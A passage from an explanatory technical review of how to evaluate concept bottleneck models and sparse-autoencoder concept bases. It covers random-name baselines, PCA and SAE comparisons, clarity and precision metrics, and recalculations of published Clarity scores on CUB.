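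The non-linear step also costs accuracy, and Tapli and colleagues recover some of it by distillation. They train a linear probe on the same embedding and use it as a teacher. The CBM's label predictor then learns to match the teacher's outputs as well as the true labels. The supplement separates the two effects on ImageNet100, where the probe itself reaches 91.30%:

| Concept encoder | Without distillation | With distillation |
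|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

(The main text gives 85.47% for the last figure.) The bottleneck thus lowers accuracy by about 9 points for the non-linear CBM without distillation and about 6 with it. The linear CBM with distillation loses the least, less than 1 point, but its names also matter least, so ranking the four designs by lost accuracy would favor the one with the least informative explanations. On Places365, a set of photographs of places, distillation helps less, raising accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, while the probe reaches 47.33%.

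Tapli and colleagues warn that distilled models still need testing for leakage, since they may encode label information outside the declared concepts. The concern is reasonable because the teacher uses the whole embedding, with no concepts in between, and training rewards the student for using anything in the concept scores that helps reproduce the teacher's output. Distillation can therefore reduce the accuracy lost to the bottleneck either by making better use of the concepts or by exploiting information that their names don't express, and measuring accuracy doesn't show which happened.

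The accuracy loss also depends on which VLM supplies the concept scores. With the same ResNet-50 embedding and distillation, accuracy is 85.56% with SAIL, 89.16% with CLIP and 90.12% with SigLIP, so the loss ranges from about 1 to 6 points. Tapli and colleagues report the test with random strings only for SAIL, so it is unclear whether SigLIP's smaller loss reflects better concept scores or a less restrictive bottleneck.

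### Judging a list of concepts before training

Training a second CBM on random words takes time. Tapli and colleagues propose an entropy measure that compares lists of concepts without training any CBM. They score every concept in a photograph with a VLM, standardise the scores and keep the 100 highest. Softmax turns these into probabilities p, and the measure is their entropy, −Σ p ln p. A low value means a few concepts stand out. With four concepts, for example, the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, while four equal ones have an entropy of 1.39. For 100 concepts the maximum is 4.61. A second version first averages the scores over all photographs of a class, so it reflects which concepts distinguish the classes.

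On ImageNet100 with SAIL, the relevant concepts have an average entropy of 3.66, compared with 4.50 for the Roman-law terms and 4.57 for the random strings. The gap is narrower on CUB, where the bird attributes average 4.31 and the Roman-law terms 4.49.

The supplement describes the separation as consistent across VLMs, but its figures for CLIP don't support this. With CLIP on ImageNet100, the relevant concepts score 4.479 and Roman law scores 4.480. On CUB, Roman law scores better than the bird attributes, at 4.42 against 4.46. Tapli and colleagues caution that no single threshold works for every VLM and that a list has to be assessed separately for each. Since many existing CBMs use CLIP, the measure is of limited use for checking those models. Like task accuracy, the measure also stays the same when two concepts swap names.

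### What a tie with random names means

Real names can be correct even if random names do as well. Suppose the rows of V measure red wings and cone-shaped beaks perfectly. Replacing V with a random invertible matrix gives the same accuracy, because the label predictor can reproduce the probe from either bottleneck. The two models tie even though only the first has names that fit its scores. A tie therefore shows only that task accuracy provides no evidence for the names.

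Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiments on a synthetic dataset called Elements show how wide the range is. Each image contains one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and there are 36 classes. Because the true concepts are known, the usual label predictor can be replaced with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. The first row of this table comes from a model whose concept scores learned from correct labels on images like those in the task, and the others from models with various defects:

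| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, learned predictor | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True labels on very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With a learned predictor, every model classifies almost perfectly. A random control that also scored 1.00 would tie with both the first model, whose names fit, and the last, whose names mostly don't. The correct rule separates them because it can't adapt to what the scores encode. It uses the score called "striped" as a measure of stripes, so accuracy drops if that score doesn't indicate stripes. In the last row, accuracy falls almost to the 3% expected from guessing. This last model still has a concept accuracy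 of 0.85, but Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the detector often failed to recognise concepts that were present, so many of its correct answers are likely to be about absent concepts.

The test with the correct rule works because concepts define the classes in Elements. Few photographs come with such a rule. No one can state exactly which attributes make a bird a cardinal in every pose and for both sexes, so for real datasets the fit between names and scores must be measured directly.

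If a named CBM beats its random control by 25 points, its scores are better suited to the task than the control's. This doesn't show which name belongs to which score, because the comparison tests the list of concepts as a whole.

### When a few concepts beat the whole embedding

With enough training data, a linear probe usually sets the upper limit on a CBM's accuracy, but with few examples the CBM can be more accurate. A probe on an embedding of 512 numbers has 512 weights per class, too many to estimate from 40 photographs, while a CBM with 20 concepts has only 20.

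*A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024) analyses this trade-off for linear models on embeddings such as CLIP's. It divides the error of a concept model into two parts. The first shrinks, relative to the error of a model on the raw embedding, as the list of concepts gets shorter. The second is proportional to the misspecification ε, the squared length of the part of the ideal weights that lies outside the space spanned by the concepts. Misspecification matters more as the number of training examples grows, so short lists should do better when examples are scarce, and longer lists, which leave less out, should do better when examples are plentiful.

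The direction of this result is more reliable than its exact formula, because the formula's proof uses a rule for inverting products of matrices that doesn't hold in general. Suppose the labels follow a linear rule exactly, and 20 concepts from a 512-dimensional embedding capture that rule completely. Then 20 suitable examples are enough to solve for the 20 weights, and the error should be zero. The formula gives an error less than 4% below that of the raw embedding, which greatly understates the benefit of using the concepts.

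The choice of concepts also affects misspecification. The ideal weights (1, −1) from the earlier example have a squared length of 2. A single concept with the direction (1, −1) captures them completely, so ε is 0. A single concept with the direction (1, 2), picked without regard to the task, leaves an ε of 1.8. Random directions can make up for this only if there are many of them, and with a long list there are no longer few weights to estimate. Named concepts should therefore differ most from random ones when both the list and the training set are small.

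Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested the prediction about list length on CIFAR-10, with concepts proposed by GPT-4 and training sets of 40 to 10,000 images. Lists of fewer than 100 concepts did better with few examples, and lists of more than 200 did better with many. This agrees with the theory, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the names, because part of the gain over the raw embedding comes from having fewer weights, and a short list of random directions would also benefit from that.

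A second set of experiments does depend on people understanding the concepts. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs on images in which most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. A classifier on the raw embedding can use the background as a shortcut. They checked by hand that the CBM's list contained no concepts related to the surroundings, which was possible because the concepts had names. Nobody could have done the same check on 2,500 random strings. The CBM was more accurate than the raw embedding, and its advantage grew as the training data became more unbalanced. In 12 further tests, where one of the animals or vehicles appeared in a new setting, the CBM was more accurate every time, typically by more than 10 points.

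## Comparing named concepts with components found without names

Random words are a weak baseline when the label predictor is limited to a few of them. A stronger baseline is a set of components learned from the embeddings without any words. If 50 such components classify birds much better than 50 named concepts, the embedding contains useful information that the named concepts miss.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first k components keep at least as much of the variance as any other k directions. In an embedding of 512 numbers, 50 random directions keep about 10% of the variance on average, while the first 50 principal components can keep most of it. However, the directions with the most variation may not matter for the label, as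 when the first component in a set of bird photographs tracks the brightness of the sky.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns an encoder, which turns the embedding h into a list of unit activations z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets most activations to zero, for example by keeping only the largest few. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ. Each unit's column of W_dec is its direction in the embedding space, so the rebuilt embedding is a weighted sum of the active units' directions plus a constant. There are usually many more units than numbers in the embedding. Different photographs activate different units, whereas every photograph activates almost all of the principal components.

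### Attaching names afterwards

DN-CBM, the model from *Discover-then-Name*, trains an SAE on CLIP embeddings and names each unit with the word from a fixed vocabulary whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the unit's direction. Every unit therefore gets a name, even if no word in the vocabulary fits. Suppose a unit responds to ponds, but the vocabulary doesn't include "pond". The closest word might be "duck", with a similarity of 0.31, ahead of "boat" at 0.27. The explanation of a photograph of an empty pond would then list "duck", and the model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

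Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, found that the search works well for general concepts but fails for detailed ones. In their SAE, the first units learn to rebuild the embedding on their own, and later units add detail. A unit for leatherback turtles may therefore encode only what distinguishes them from other turtles, which leaves its direction far from the phrase "leatherback turtle". To correct for this, *CFM* looks for more general units that are active wherever the detailed unit is, and adds their directions to the detailed unit's direction before searching.

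*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) uses a stricter procedure for medical images. Each component is an axis with two opposite poles. A medical VLM scores a fixed list of terms on the images nearest each pole, and the researchers compare only images with the same diagnosis, so that a term describes a finding rather than the diagnosis. They keep a term only if its scores differ between the poles by a statistically significant amount and the difference recurs on validation images. Some axes match no known term, whereas a nearest-word search always returns a word.

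### What a fair comparison holds equal

As with random words, the number of components, the label predictor and the training data should match, and so should the number of components active per input. An invented example shows why. Four equally common species combine a red or black wing with a cone-shaped or curved beak. A CBM has the concepts "red wing", "cone-shaped beak" and "long tail". Its wing and beak scores are each right on 90% of photographs, independently of each other, and tail length doesn't help, so the CBM identifies 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the birds. PCA on the same photographs finds three components that track background brightness, wing colour and beak shape without error, with brightness always the largest. If the CBM stays as it is, any of four changes to the unnamed basis reverses the result:

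| Change to the unnamed basis | Its accuracy | More accurate basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Unnamed |
| Two components instead of three | 50% | Named |
| Only the largest component active in each photograph | 25% | Named |
| One non-zero weight per species in the label predictor | At most 75% | Named |
| Components learned only from black-winged birds | 50% | Named |

### Rebuilding embeddings from words

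Similar mismatches occur in published comparisons. SpLiCE approximates each input's embedding by a weighted sum of the text vectors of a few words, solving for the weights separately each time. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRACE, which learns a single mapping for all inputs. The mapping is trained so that the rebuilt embeddings preserve the similarities between inputs, rather than to reproduce each embedding exactly.

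One test by Peirone and colleagues uses 610 pairs of videos that people had rated for similarity in action, location and other respects. When one video's original embedding is compared with the other video's caption, the results have a rank correlation of 51.7 with those ratings (100 would be perfect agreement). GRACE's rebuilt embeddings reach only 41.5 in the same comparison. GRACE reaches 56.3 when the two videos' concept weights are compared instead, and Peirone and colleagues conclude that the concepts filter out irrelevant information. But using concept weights changes how similarity is measured as well as how the videos are represented.

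Peirone and colleagues also trained sparse classifiers to predict from the concept weights what a video shows, such as cooking or sports:

| Method | Mean average precision | Disentanglement | Concepts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | 86.1 | 8.9 | 633 |
| GRACE | 73.3 | 53.9 | 28 |

Disentanglement is high here when each concept matters to few kinds of video. SpLiCE predicts better, but different kinds of video share many of its concepts, and its classifiers use more than 20 times as many concepts. The table therefore doesn't show which method would predict better with 28 concepts each. GRACE's training also used the labels that the classifiers later had to predict, although a version trained without those labels scored almost the same.

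The length of a vocabulary can also overstate how varied its words are. In GRACE's list of 2,139 words, 343 directions account for 90% of the squared length of all the text vectors. Peirone and colleagues shortened the list by repeatedly choosing the word that adds most to those already chosen. The correlation with human ratings falls from 56.3 with the full list to 51.4 with 343 words and 42.1 with 79. They describe the list as heavily compressible without significant loss, which is reasonable for the cut to 343 words but not for the cut to 79. A list of 414 words written by GPT-5.4 reaches 52.3, so a short vocabulary doesn't have to come from the data.

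### Accuracy and names can rank models differently

Huang and colleagues' experiments include a fairly direct comparison of concepts named in advance with concepts discovered first. They ran the label-free CBM and DN-CBM on the same frozen medical VLM, MedSigLIP, each with a sparse linear label predictor. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, except for chest x-rays, where they measure how well the model ranks images with a finding above images without it:

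| Images | Linear probe | DN-CBM | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 77.5 | 66.5 | 65.5 |
| Blood cells | 97.6 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| Unstained white blood cells | 69.6 | 65.2 | 47.0 |
| Bone-marrow cells | 68.1 | 55.5 | 50.6 |
| Chest x-rays | 80.5 | 79.2 | 79.7 |

The discovered concepts do better than the named ones on four of the five datasets, with a gap of 18 points on unstained cells. Huang and colleagues found that MedSigLIP could recognise only 4 of the 30 terms describing cell structure in bone-marrow cells, but the probe shows that MedSigLIP's embedding contains much of the information needed to classify those cells. The loss on bone-marrow cells therefore comes largely from scoring concepts by name, and adding more terms that MedSigLIP can't recognise would not fix it. The two CBMs may differ in their number of concepts, so small gaps, such as the one on skin lesions,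 mean little.

Wittenmayer and colleagues tested the names of discovered concepts separately from accuracy. For each image in the COCO validation set of everyday scenes, they took the names of a model's ten strongest concepts and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each was present. For a baseline, they drew ten names at random from the same model's concepts. Each model needs its own baseline because a model with many concepts for common things, such as "person" and "table", would get many names right by chance. For example, using the concept scores to choose names would add 20 percentage points for a model that rises from a baseline of 50% to 70%, but 45 points for one that rises from 15% to 60%.

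CFM scored 42.8 percentage points above its floor, compared with 26.2 for MSAE, another SAE method, and 20.4 for DN-CBM. On ImageNet, DN-CBM is slightly more accurate than CFM, at 79.5% against 78.9%, and a linear probe reaches 80.2%. Choosing between CFM and DN-CBM by accuracy would therefore favour DN-CBM, even though its names do worse. The accuracies are not strictly comparable, because CFM activates about 12 units for each small patch of a photograph and then combines the patches, so many more than 12 units can contribute to a prediction.

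The judge's test can also accept wrong names. If a unit that responds to ponds is named "duck", the judge will mark the name as correct in every photograph of ducks on a pond, because the test checks only whether the listed things are in the picture, not what each unit responds to.

### Scoring a basis on several properties

Huang and colleagues' own model learns 144 concepts without concept labels and regroups them into a few axes, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses. For skin lesions, they compared their six axes with 19 other ways of reducing the same concepts to six components. Each property runs from 0 to 1:

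| Method | Exactness | Completeness | Distinctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping by PCA | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Grouping by k-means | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Whitened PCA | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| SAE (TopK) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| DDxBasis | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Exactness is the share of the model's preference for one diagnosis over another that the axes account for. Completeness is how well the axes predict the 144 concept scores, compared with how well the same number of principal components predict them. Yeh and colleagues define completeness differently, by comparing classification accuracies. Distinctness is high when the axes are uncorrelated among images of the same diagnosis. Coherence is high when concepts at one pole of an axis rise together while those at the opposite pole fall.

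The methods have similar completeness, but their distinctness varies by a factor of two. A basis that matches PCA's completeness with the same number of components has therefore kept most of the information in the concept scores, but its axes may still overlap. There is also a trade-off between distinctness and coherence. When Huang and colleagues removed the part of training that keeps axes distinct, distinctness fell to 0.39 and coherence rose to 0.99. When they removed the part that makes poles coherent, distinctness was 0.97 and coherence was 0.29. Their full model was trained for both properties and most of the alternatives were not, so its good balance confirms that the training works but isn't independent evidence that doctors would find the axes clearer.

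### Testing sparse autoencoders in language models

The most direct tests of SAEs against simple baselines come from language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE features consistently beat its baselines on automated interpretability scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used a harder control, training SAEs on language models with random parameters. In many settings, the interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained models, so a high average score doesn't show that the features capture anything the model has learned.

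Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They either froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. To score interpretability, one language model described what activates a unit, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages activate it. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues report these main results:

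| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline with limited movement comes closest to a trained SAE on most tests, but it is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful learned direction, whereas a purely random direction in the language model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have about 0.02. Stricter baselines do worse on some tests. With a fully frozen decoder, the editing score is 0.57 to 0.62, and the SAE accounts for 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a trained one.

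But the fully frozen decoder can match the trained SAE at detecting a concept from one unit, and both scored 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of units, since some of the 73,728 will track almost any concept by chance. They also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

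Linear probes set a different standard because they learn from labels. On artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974 for linear probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE. The probes had labels for every feature, which the SAE lacked, so the gap reflects the value of those labels as well as the quality of the SAE. According to *SynthSAEBench*, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also found that SAEs do worse than supervised probes in real language models.

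Giving one method more of a text than another can also distort the comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that part of the apparent advantage of SAE units pooled over a whole text disappeared in that study once ordinary probes could also use the whole text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a better-matched design, which pools activations over the same part of each text and compares probes on selected SAE features with probes on the full activations, on the first principal component alone, and on 20 randomly chosen active SAE features. The evidence is disputed for steering, which means changing a model's output through its activations. *AxBench* (2025) found simple baselines better than SAEs, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can do better.

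### When names are worth a loss of accuracy

An unnamed basis helps estimate how much accuracy a given number of components can provide. If named concepts fall far short under matched conditions, as the label-free CBM seems to on unstained cells, the concept list or its scoring needs improvement. A smaller loss may be worth accepting because people can check named concepts against what they know. On ImageNet, GRACE lowers CLIP's accuracy without further training from 61.9% to 48.0%. This is a large loss, but GRACE also shows that the strongest concept for rickshaws is "tokyo", and that "casio g" is among the strongest for digital clocks and oscilloscopes. Anyone reading the list can see that these are associations with a place and a brand, whereas finding the same problem in a principal component would require looking through photographs.

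Components that are named only after they are found can sometimes be checked in the same way, without restricting the model to a vocabulary in advance. Huang and colleagues added a green dot to 90% of melanoma images and 5% of other training images, and one pole of one axis captured most of the dot's effect on melanoma predictions. MedSigLIP labelled that pole "a green dot". On test images where the dot appeared on other diagnoses instead, removing the axis raised balanced accuracy from 58.1% to 78.0%. MedSigLIP could produce this label only because "a green dot" was in its list of candidate terms. A shortcut missing from the list might also have been captured by one axis, but with no name or a misleading one.

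## Clarity as agreement between a concept's name and its score

"Red wing" is a clear name for a concept if a reader who knows only the name can tell when the concept's score will be high. Finding a misleading name therefore requires comparing the name with how the score behaves. Researchers also use "clarity" to mean that the list of active concepts is short, or that the examples that activate a unit most strongly closely resemble one another.

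An explanation can be short and use units that each respond to similar-looking photographs, but still give those units the wrong names. For example, the unit that responds to ponds is named "duck", so a reader who sees that name will expect a duck. The photographs that activate the unit most strongly still look alike, because they all show ponds, and the explanation is still short if only two units are active in each photograph.

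### How alike the examples look

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, measure clarity without using the concept's name. For each unit of an image network, they collect the photographs that activate it most, crop them to the parts that cause the activation, and embed the crops with a model such as CLIP. Clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of crops. If three crops have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, and the unit's clarity is 0.79.

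Renaming the pond unit from "duck" to "pond" leaves this number unchanged. A unit with a fitting name can also have a low value, because examples of an abstract concept may look unrelated. Photographs of a symmetrical leaf, face and building have little in common in CLIP's space, even if a unit called "symmetrical" responds only to symmetrical things.

SemanticLens measures polysemanticity, the tendency of one unit to respond to several different things, separately from clarity. It sorts the unit's examples into two groups and subtracts the similarity between the groups from 1. A unit with a cluttered background in every example and a unit with two distinct themes may both have low clarity, but only the second should have high polysemanticity. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives a condition that a good measure of polysemanticity must meet, and finds that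 the widely used ones mostly fail to meet it. The paper also shows, under simplified assumptions, that SAEs exploit the fact that some concepts often occur together, because this lets them rebuild the data better with few active units.

### Whether a description produces the right examples

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, begin with the name. They study language models, where the units are neurons or SAE features and each name is a short description. A second language model writes texts that fit the description, and FADE compares how strongly these texts and random natural passages activate the unit:

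clarity = |2p − 1|

Here p is the share of pairs of one written text and one random passage in which the written text activates the unit more. Suppose three written texts produce activations of 5, 4 and 1, and four random passages produce 0, 0, 2 and 3. The written text has the higher activation in 10 of the 12 pairs, so p is 0.83 and clarity is 0.67. If the description has nothing to do with the unit, p should be about 0.5 and clarity about 0. Because of the absolute value, units that encode a concept by becoming less active can also score high.

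FADE scores clarity alongside responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. For responsiveness and purity, a language model rates whether natural passages express the described concept. Responsiveness applies the formula above to the passages with and without the concept. Purity is average precision, which falls when passages without the concept also activate the unit strongly. Faithfulness measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

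In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, a feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described only as "belt". Clarity is low because texts written about belts do not activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity are high because the description is close enough to the passages that do activate it. Puri and colleagues also warn that high clarity does not guarantee a single meaning. For example, a unit that responds to belts and to three unrelated topics would have high clarity under the name "belt", since belt texts activate it.

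The two kinds of score can also rank sets of units differently. Neurons in Gemma-2, a small language model from Google, had an average clarity of 0.67 and purity of 0.61, while SAE features from the same layer averaged 0.57 for clarity and 0.69 for purity. The SAE features respond to fewer things, but they are harder to describe precisely enough to write a text that activates them. In a larger SAE with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000, clarity fell to 0.46, perhaps because the features were even more specific. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language, uses the same four scores and also uses clarity to test whether a description can generate activating text.

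### The Clarity score

Panousis and Marcos use the word for a single number that combines three others. Their tests on CUB use all 312 attributes, with separate labels for each photograph, which contain some annotation errors. The components are:

- Sparsity: the share of concepts that are inactive in a photograph, averaged over photographs.
- Precision: the share of active concepts that the annotators marked as present, averaged in the same way.
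- Accuracy: task accuracy, here in predicting the species.

The Clarity score is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

Precision starts from the active concepts and checks their names, so its closest relative in FADE is purity. The Clarity score has no counterpart to FADE's clarity:

| Measure | What it checks | Does swapping two names change it? |
|---|---|---|
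| SemanticLens clarity | Whether a unit's strongest examples look alike | No |
| FADE clarity | Whether texts written from the name activate the unit | Yes |
| FADE purity | Whether texts that activate the unit fit the name | Yes |
| Sparsity | Whether few concepts are active | No |
| Precision | Whether the active concepts are present | Yes |
| Clarity score | Sparsity, precision and task accuracy together | Yes, through precision only |

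The CUB model with the highest Clarity score takes its concept scores from a linear predictor trained on the attribute labels. A learned gate for each concept decides, photograph by photograph, whether that score reaches the label predictor. Its sparsity is 0.966, its precision 0.538 and its accuracy 0.775, so

Clarity = 3 / (1.035 + 1.859 + 1.290) = 0.72

On average, about 11 of the 312 concepts are active, and roughly 6 of those are correct. Another model takes its concept scores directly from CLIP and uses a different kind of gate. It identifies more birds, with an accuracy of 0.832, but its sparsity is 0.837 and its precision 0.153:

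Clarity = 3 / (1.195 + 6.536 + 1.202) = 0.34

(Panousis and Marcos report 0.33.) This model activates about 51 concepts per photograph, of which only about 8 are correct. An ordinary average would give the two models 0.76 and 0.61. The harmonic mean separates them more because it depends on a sum of reciprocals, and this model's low precision has a large reciprocal that makes up most of that sum.

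Precision is low largely because CLIP is poor at scoring bird attributes. Before adding any gates, Panousis and Marcos found that CLIP scored a present attribute above an absent one only 54–57% of the time, depending on the CLIP network, compared with 50% for guessing and 86–88% for the trained predictor. Concept accuracy reflects little of this difference. Of two models with the same type of gate, the one using CLIP's scores had a concept accuracy of 88.2% and a precision of 0.181, while the one using the predictor's scores had 89.1% and 0.444.

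The pattern is similar on SUN, a dataset of 14,340 scene photographs with 102 attributes. The model with the best Clarity score, 0.51, has 56.4% accuracy, while the most accurate model, at 65.1%, has a Clarity score of 0.23.

### Comparing types of CBM

Panousis and Marcos also scored several established designs on CUB, giving all of them the 312 attributes as concepts and the same CLIP network for embeddings. The last column below applies the three-part formula to the published components:

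| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Published Clarity | Recalculated Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor with learned gates | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| Standard CBM | 61.7% | 0.936 | 0.653 | 0.634 | 0.711 |
| Predictor, 32 highest scores | 60.7% | 0.900 | 0.547 | 0.567 | 0.654 |
| CLIP with learned gates | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.183 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| CLIP, 32 highest scores | 43.2% | 0.900 | 0.171 | 0.231 | 0.324 |
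| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 0.832 | 0.109 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| Sparse-CBM | 34.2% | 0.838 | 0.100 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Label-free CBM | 74.1% | 0.902 | 0.0006 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The published value for the standard CBM is the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy only. The values for the two models that keep the 32 highest scores are also too low for the three-part formula, although they don't exactly match the two-part one. The inconsistency matters most at the top of the table, where the learned gates appear to beat the standard CBM by 0.08. When the same formula is used for both, the lead is less than 0.01, and with precision and accuracy alone, the two models tie at 0.63.

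They reach these similar scores in different ways. The names of the standard CBM's active concepts fit the photograph more often, while the gated model identifies more species. The standard CBM ranks second on Clarity because the score includes accuracy, which also means that a graph of Clarity against accuracy does not compare two independent quantities.

### Choosing the threshold

The standard CBM in the table has no gates. A concept is active if its score exceeds a threshold, and Panousis and Marcos train a new label predictor for each threshold they try. These are some of the results:

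| Threshold | Active concepts | Precision | Accuracy | Published Clarity | Recalculated Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 298 | 0.106 | 81.1% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 249 | 0.126 | 81.3% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 0.352 | 79.3% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 0.524 | 72.4% | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.653 | 61.7% | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.767 | 46.9% | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.878 | 15.4% | 0.26 | 0.35 |

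Accuracy peaks at 81.3%, when about 249 concepts are active and seven out of eight of them are absent from the photograph. The published Clarity score peaks at 0.63, where accuracy is only 61.7%, and the three-part formula peaks at the same threshold. Tuning the model for accuracy would therefore select an explanation that lists hundreds of concepts, most of them wrong.

Some of the accuracy is lost because a high threshold removes legitimate evidence from the label predictor's input. For example, a very low score for "red wing" is useful evidence against a cardinal. Precision counts a concept that is active but absent as an error, even when the model correctly uses its score as evidence of absence.

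The model with a threshold of 0.7 can also be compared more closely with the gated model, since both activate about ten concepts. The gated model is 31 percentage points more accurate, but its precision is 0.23 lower. Panousis and Marcos call this the flexibility-interpretability trade-off, in which a model can gain accuracy by using concepts that help separate the species but are not in the picture. Comparing concept lists of similar length shows the trade-off more clearly than comparing the Clarity scores, which are 0.67 and 0.72.

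### Different meanings of "active"

Precision directly compares names with scores only if active concepts are those with high scores. This holds for the standard CBM and for the models that keep the 32 highest scores. In the gated models, a concept is active when its gate is open, and the gates learn only from the species labels. A gate can open for "red wing" when the score is 0.02. If the wing is black, precision counts this as an error, even though the low score is correct.

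For post-hoc, sparse and label-free CBMs, Panousis and Marcos call a concept active if the absolute value of its contribution (score times weight) exceeds a threshold. In the cardinal example, "black wing" has a contribution of size 0.1, so it is active at a threshold of 0.05. This lowers precision because the wing is red, although the concept's low score was correct and helped identify the bird by counting only slightly against the cardinal class.

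This choice can matter a great deal. In Aysel and colleagues' post-hoc CBM, the concepts with the highest scores were mostly present in the photograph, but those with the largest contributions often were not. Low precision for a model in this group may therefore come from its weights, its scores or both.

### What random choices would score

A model that activates concepts at random gets a precision equal to the share of concepts that are present. The threshold table gives an estimate of that share for CUB. At a threshold of 0.0001, nearly all the concepts are active, so the precision of 0.106 is close to that share. Sparse-CBM's precision is 0.101 when 99% of its concepts are active. Chance precision is therefore about 0.10, which corresponds to about 31 concepts present per photograph.

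The post-hoc CBM, at 0.109, and Sparse-CBM, at 0.100, are therefore at or very near chance. Sparse-CBM's precision also stays at about 0.10 when stricter thresholds cut the share of active concepts from 99% to 2%, so its largest contributions are no more likely than the others to come from concepts in the photograph. Panousis and Marcos describe these designs as relying on semantically misaligned features. The figures support the stronger claim that, by this test, knowing which concepts are active gives almost no information about what is visible.

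The Clarity score makes such models look better than that. With a precision of 0.10 and perfect accuracy and sparsity, it is 3 / (1 + 10 + 1), or 0.25, so values up to 0.25 can arise without any agreement between the names and the picture. One remedy is to rescale precision so that chance becomes 0, as the completeness formula does for accuracy:

adjusted precision = (precision − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10)

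The best gated model then has an adjusted precision of 0.49, the more accurate CLIP model 0.06 and the post-hoc CBM 0.01. Their Clarity scores fall from 0.72, 0.34 and 0.25 to 0.68, 0.15 and 0.03. The exact values depend on the estimate of chance, but the gap between the best gated model and the other two grows considerably.

The label-free CBM's precision of 0.0006 is far below chance and is probably an error. At its sparsity of 0.902, about 30 concepts are active per photograph, and random choices would get about 3 of them right. The reported precision means roughly one correct concept in every 55 photographs. For precision to be this low, the active concepts would have to systematically exclude the attributes present in each photograph. The rule that assigns 0 to photographs without active concepts can't explain the figure. Even if the model activated all 312 concepts in a tenth of the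 photographs and none in the rest, precision would be about 0.01. One possible cause is a mismatch between the order of the model's concepts and the order of the annotations, since label-free CBMs drop some concepts during training. Until someone explains the figure, it is not evidence that label-free CBMs have worse names than other CBMs.

### What the score leaves out

The Clarity score does not include recall, the share of present concepts that a model finds. For a photograph of a cactus wren, the annotators marked 34 attributes. The best gated model activated 12 concepts, 6 of them correct, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.18. If it had activated only two concepts, one of them correct, its precision would still be 0.5 and its sparsity would be higher. Its Clarity score would then also be higher, as long as the predicted species stayed the same.

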